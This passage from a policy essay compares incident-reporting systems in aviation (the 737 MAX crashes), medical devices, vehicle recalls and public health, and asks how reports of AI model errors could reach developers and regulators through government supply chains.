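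The roles in Annex 13 worked much as intended. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, led the investigation, and its American counterpart assisted. Australia also appointed a representative (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). The KNKT issued a preliminary report on 27 November, within the 30 days that Annex 13 allows. According to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the report contained no analysis, and the KNKT compiled it before anyone had recovered the cockpit voice recorder.

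Warnings to airlines also moved quickly. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) reproduces several of them in its appendices.

| Date | Who told whom | What the notice left out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing told its software supplier that a cockpit alert didn't work on most of the fleet | Boeing did not tell airlines |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about wrong sensor readings | The name and workings of MCAS |
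| 7 November 2018 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive | The same |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing sent airlines a message describing MCAS | A lasting fix, which did not exist yet |

In its directive, the FAA warned of "excessive nose-down attitude, significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain" and referred pilots to existing procedures. Indonesia then issued its own directive. By 13 November, Boeing and the FAA were considering changes to the software or design, according to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*.

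The alert in the first row should have lit up when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended it to be standard on every MAX, but the supplier's software linked it to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the planes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. In August 2018, a year after discovering the problem, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

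A working alert might not have saved the flight. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered it critical to safety, and a repair shop and Lion Air's mechanics had also missed chances to find the faulty sensor. But the alert could have shown the previous night's crew what was wrong when they struggled with the same fault on the same plane before landing safely. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) lists poor documentation of earlier problems among the causes. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore had an incomplete account of a near miss, as a developer would if a city reported only that "the chatbot was wrong".

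In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for similar reasons, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the EU did the same the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, 135 days after the Lion Air crash.

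The FAA, the regulator in the state of design, had the most information and was among the last to act. This may be partly because it worked so closely with Boeing. Boeing's own employees carried out some of the FAA's checks, and in a 2016 survey 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The House committee's report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, is very critical of both organisations, but much of it rests on Boeing's internal records.

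Boeing's board also did not answer a warning from Ed Pierson, a former manager at the MAX factory. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to the whole board about overworked staff and quality problems, and asked the directors to share his concerns with the FAA and with American and Indonesian investigators. The committee found no evidence that the production problems contributed to either crash, so a reply might have changed nothing. Still, governments could pass each other through formal channels only the information Boeing chose to share.

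The repair took far longer than the warnings. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped evaluate new pilot training, and experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's and Indonesia's, joined a review of the original approval. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once in response to a wrong reading and always let the pilots override it. The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Other countries made their own decisions, with the EU lifting its ban in January 2021 and Chinese airlines resuming passenger flights in January 2023.

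Foreign regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without American permission, and they could use their aircraft registers to identify which planes to ground. A German regulator could also order an AI assistant offline. But if the fault was in the underlying model, the regulator would have no list of the other assistants that used it.

### Medical devices in the European Union

The AI Act's reporting deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days closely follow those in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The medical device law has much more detail on how a complaint should reach the manufacturer.

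Suppose a German hospital uses an American infusion pump that sometimes delivers too much of a drug.

| Who | What the company must do with a complaint about a suspected incident |
|---|---|
| Distributor | Forward it immediately to the manufacturer, the manufacturer's EU representative and the importer |
| Importer | Forward it immediately to the manufacturer and the representative |
| Authorised representative | Inform the manufacturer immediately |
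| Manufacturer | Investigate, report serious incidents to the national authority and warn users about any safety measures |

A nurse can complain about a medical device to whichever company is easiest to reach, and that company must act on the complaint. The EU leaves it to member states to encourage hospitals to report incidents, and Germany requires professional users to report them. If a hospital reports directly to the authority, the authority must tell the manufacturer without delay.

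The representative has a stronger reason to take part than its counterpart under the AI Act, because it too can be liable for a defective device if the foreign manufacturer has neglected its duties.

Two further duties on device manufacturers would suit AI well. They must report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They must also tell EU authorities when they take safety measures abroad on a device they also sell in the EU, unless the reason applies only to the foreign version.

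The regulation would only partly solve the heating assistant's problem. The manufacturer is the company that sells the finished device under its own name, so its counterpart here is the integrator. If a supplier's component caused the overdose, the manufacturer would deal with that supplier through its contracts and quality system. If these rules were copied directly, the charity's complaint would reach the integrator quickly and reliably, but the developer might never hear of it. The aviation rule for engines would work better because it sends the report to both designers.

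### Recalls abroad and disease outbreaks

A company can also repair a fault in one country without disclosing it in another. In 1999, Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia after a series of accidents. No law required Ford to tell the American regulator, and Firestone did not recall the tyres in the United States until August 2000. Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn.

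If a carmaker decides on a safety recall abroad and sells the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the United States, it has five working days to tell the US regulator. The same deadline applies when a foreign government orders the recall. Carmakers must also submit a yearly list of the vehicles that count as substantially similar, so they can't wait until something goes wrong to dispute which ones do.

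An equivalent rule for AI developers might apply when a developer corrects a model or filter for customers in one country. If OpenAI fixed the second-exception error for a German ministry, it would have to tell the authorities in every country where it sold the same version. This would require little extra work, because the developer would already have found the fault. The rule wouldn't help with faults that nobody had reported.

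Governments have a comparable duty to one another under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. Officials assess whether an outbreak or other health event has a serious impact, is unusual, might spread to other countries, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Each country keeps an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

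WHO can also act on unofficial reports. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the government for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. WHO cannot fine a country that answers late.

Prompt reporting can hurt the country that reports. When South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that announced a serious flaw in its country's leading model might expect foreign customers to stop using it just as quickly.

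### How many reports arrive

In 1986, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied problems with medical devices in hospitals. Fewer than 1% of the problems were reported to the federal regulator, and more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. Doctors often can't be sure that a drug caused a symptom, just as a caseworker can't be sure that a wrong answer came from the model.

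Inspectors at the US health department found in 2012 that hospit­al staff had recorded only 14% of harm to patients in the hospitals' own reporting systems. In a 2025 report, the inspectors found that hospitals had captured about half. They may have counted slightly differently in the two reports, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. In a 2025 *BMJ* study of manufacturers' reports of device problems to the US regulator, about 71% could be confirmed as on time. The study could not cover problems that manufacturers never reported.

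Aviation has the best reporting rate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the American database. The database draws on at least 10 smaller reporting systems as well as the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. A wildlife collision is also much easier to recognise than a drug side effect, and several people may notice it.

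None of these rates applies directly to AI. But if students were as unlikely to complain as doctors were to report side effects, the charity's three students would represent about 50. If the city, the integrator and the host then each passed on 80% of the complaints they received, only about half would reach the developer.

People also tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. A regulator that waits for residents to write in will probably miss most of the complaints that reach the integrator's help desk.

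### Penalties, confidentiality and trust

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established systems, so their study is more useful for comparing such systems than for estimating how often new ones fail.

A single reporting system rarely works well for both punishing violations and learning from incidents, because people are less open with a body that may fine them. Industries therefore tend to require reports of severe harm and to collect reports of near misses through voluntary, often confidential channels.

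Compulsory reporting can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite research finding that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that required reports in those cases. An AI law that exempted "known limitations of the model" would invite companies to leave incidents unreported in a similar way.

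The best-known confidential system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others can report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

When the US rail regulator set up a similar system, also with NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it didn't work. Evidently a trusted host and a promise of confidentiality are not enough if companies see little benefit in joining. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since these companies compete fiercely and already withhold information about their models. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other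 voluntary programmes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view after studying incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent board to investigate the worst cases. For the heating assistant, the integrator could be required to report serious harm, its engineers could report near misses in confidence, and the charity could use a public form, but someone would have to read the reports from all three.

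### What AI could borrow, and what it lacks

Several of these rules need little more than a change in the law or a contract. A company that receives a complaint can forward it to the integrator and the developer even if no one has certified the model. A developer can tell foreign authorities about a correction it has already made. An investigator can send an incomplete first notice, and a developer can answer a recommendation within 90 days.

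Other rules work because of things that AI doesn't have.

| What the older systems rely on | What a government chain has instead |
|---|---|
| Licensed pilots and mechanics with a professional duty to report | Caseworkers with no special training, and residents |
| Serial numbers and registers that show who has the product | A model name that the customer may not know, and settings that change between releases |
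| Flight recorders that survive a crash | Logs that the host may delete after 30 days or never keep |
| A state of design that approved the product and must pass on warnings | A home state with no such duty |

Public bodies could fill the first two gaps at moderate cost. A ministry could train a few people in each office to recognise and record model errors. It could also keep a list of every assistant in use, including the model and version each one runs on. A national authority that held those lists could warn all the affected offices in an afternoon.

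Flight recorders are harder to copy because they keep a limited set of measurements and sounds from a small crew at work, while a complete log of the heating assistant would hold the incomes and family troubles of thousands of residents. The city could instead preserve only the relevant conversations as soon as someone complained. This would protect other people's privacy, but any conversations deleted before the complaint would be missing. Even a complete log might not explain the error, because it would record the question and the answer but not why the model ignored the exception.

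The largest gap is that AI has no equivalent of aviation's "state of design", the country responsible for overseeing an aircraft's design. The FAA examined the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, and a treaty obliges the United States to send safety instructions to every country that registers the plane. No American agency has to approve a language model before a foreign government uses it, and no treaty requires the United States to pass on a warning. Governments could even disagree about which country should have this role if an American company trained a model, a German integrator fine-tuned it and a French host ran it. Aviation deals with this by giving separate duties to the countries where companies designed the aircraft, the engine and the modification. Governments could divide the duties for AI similarly, but the developer's home country would have to agree to its share.
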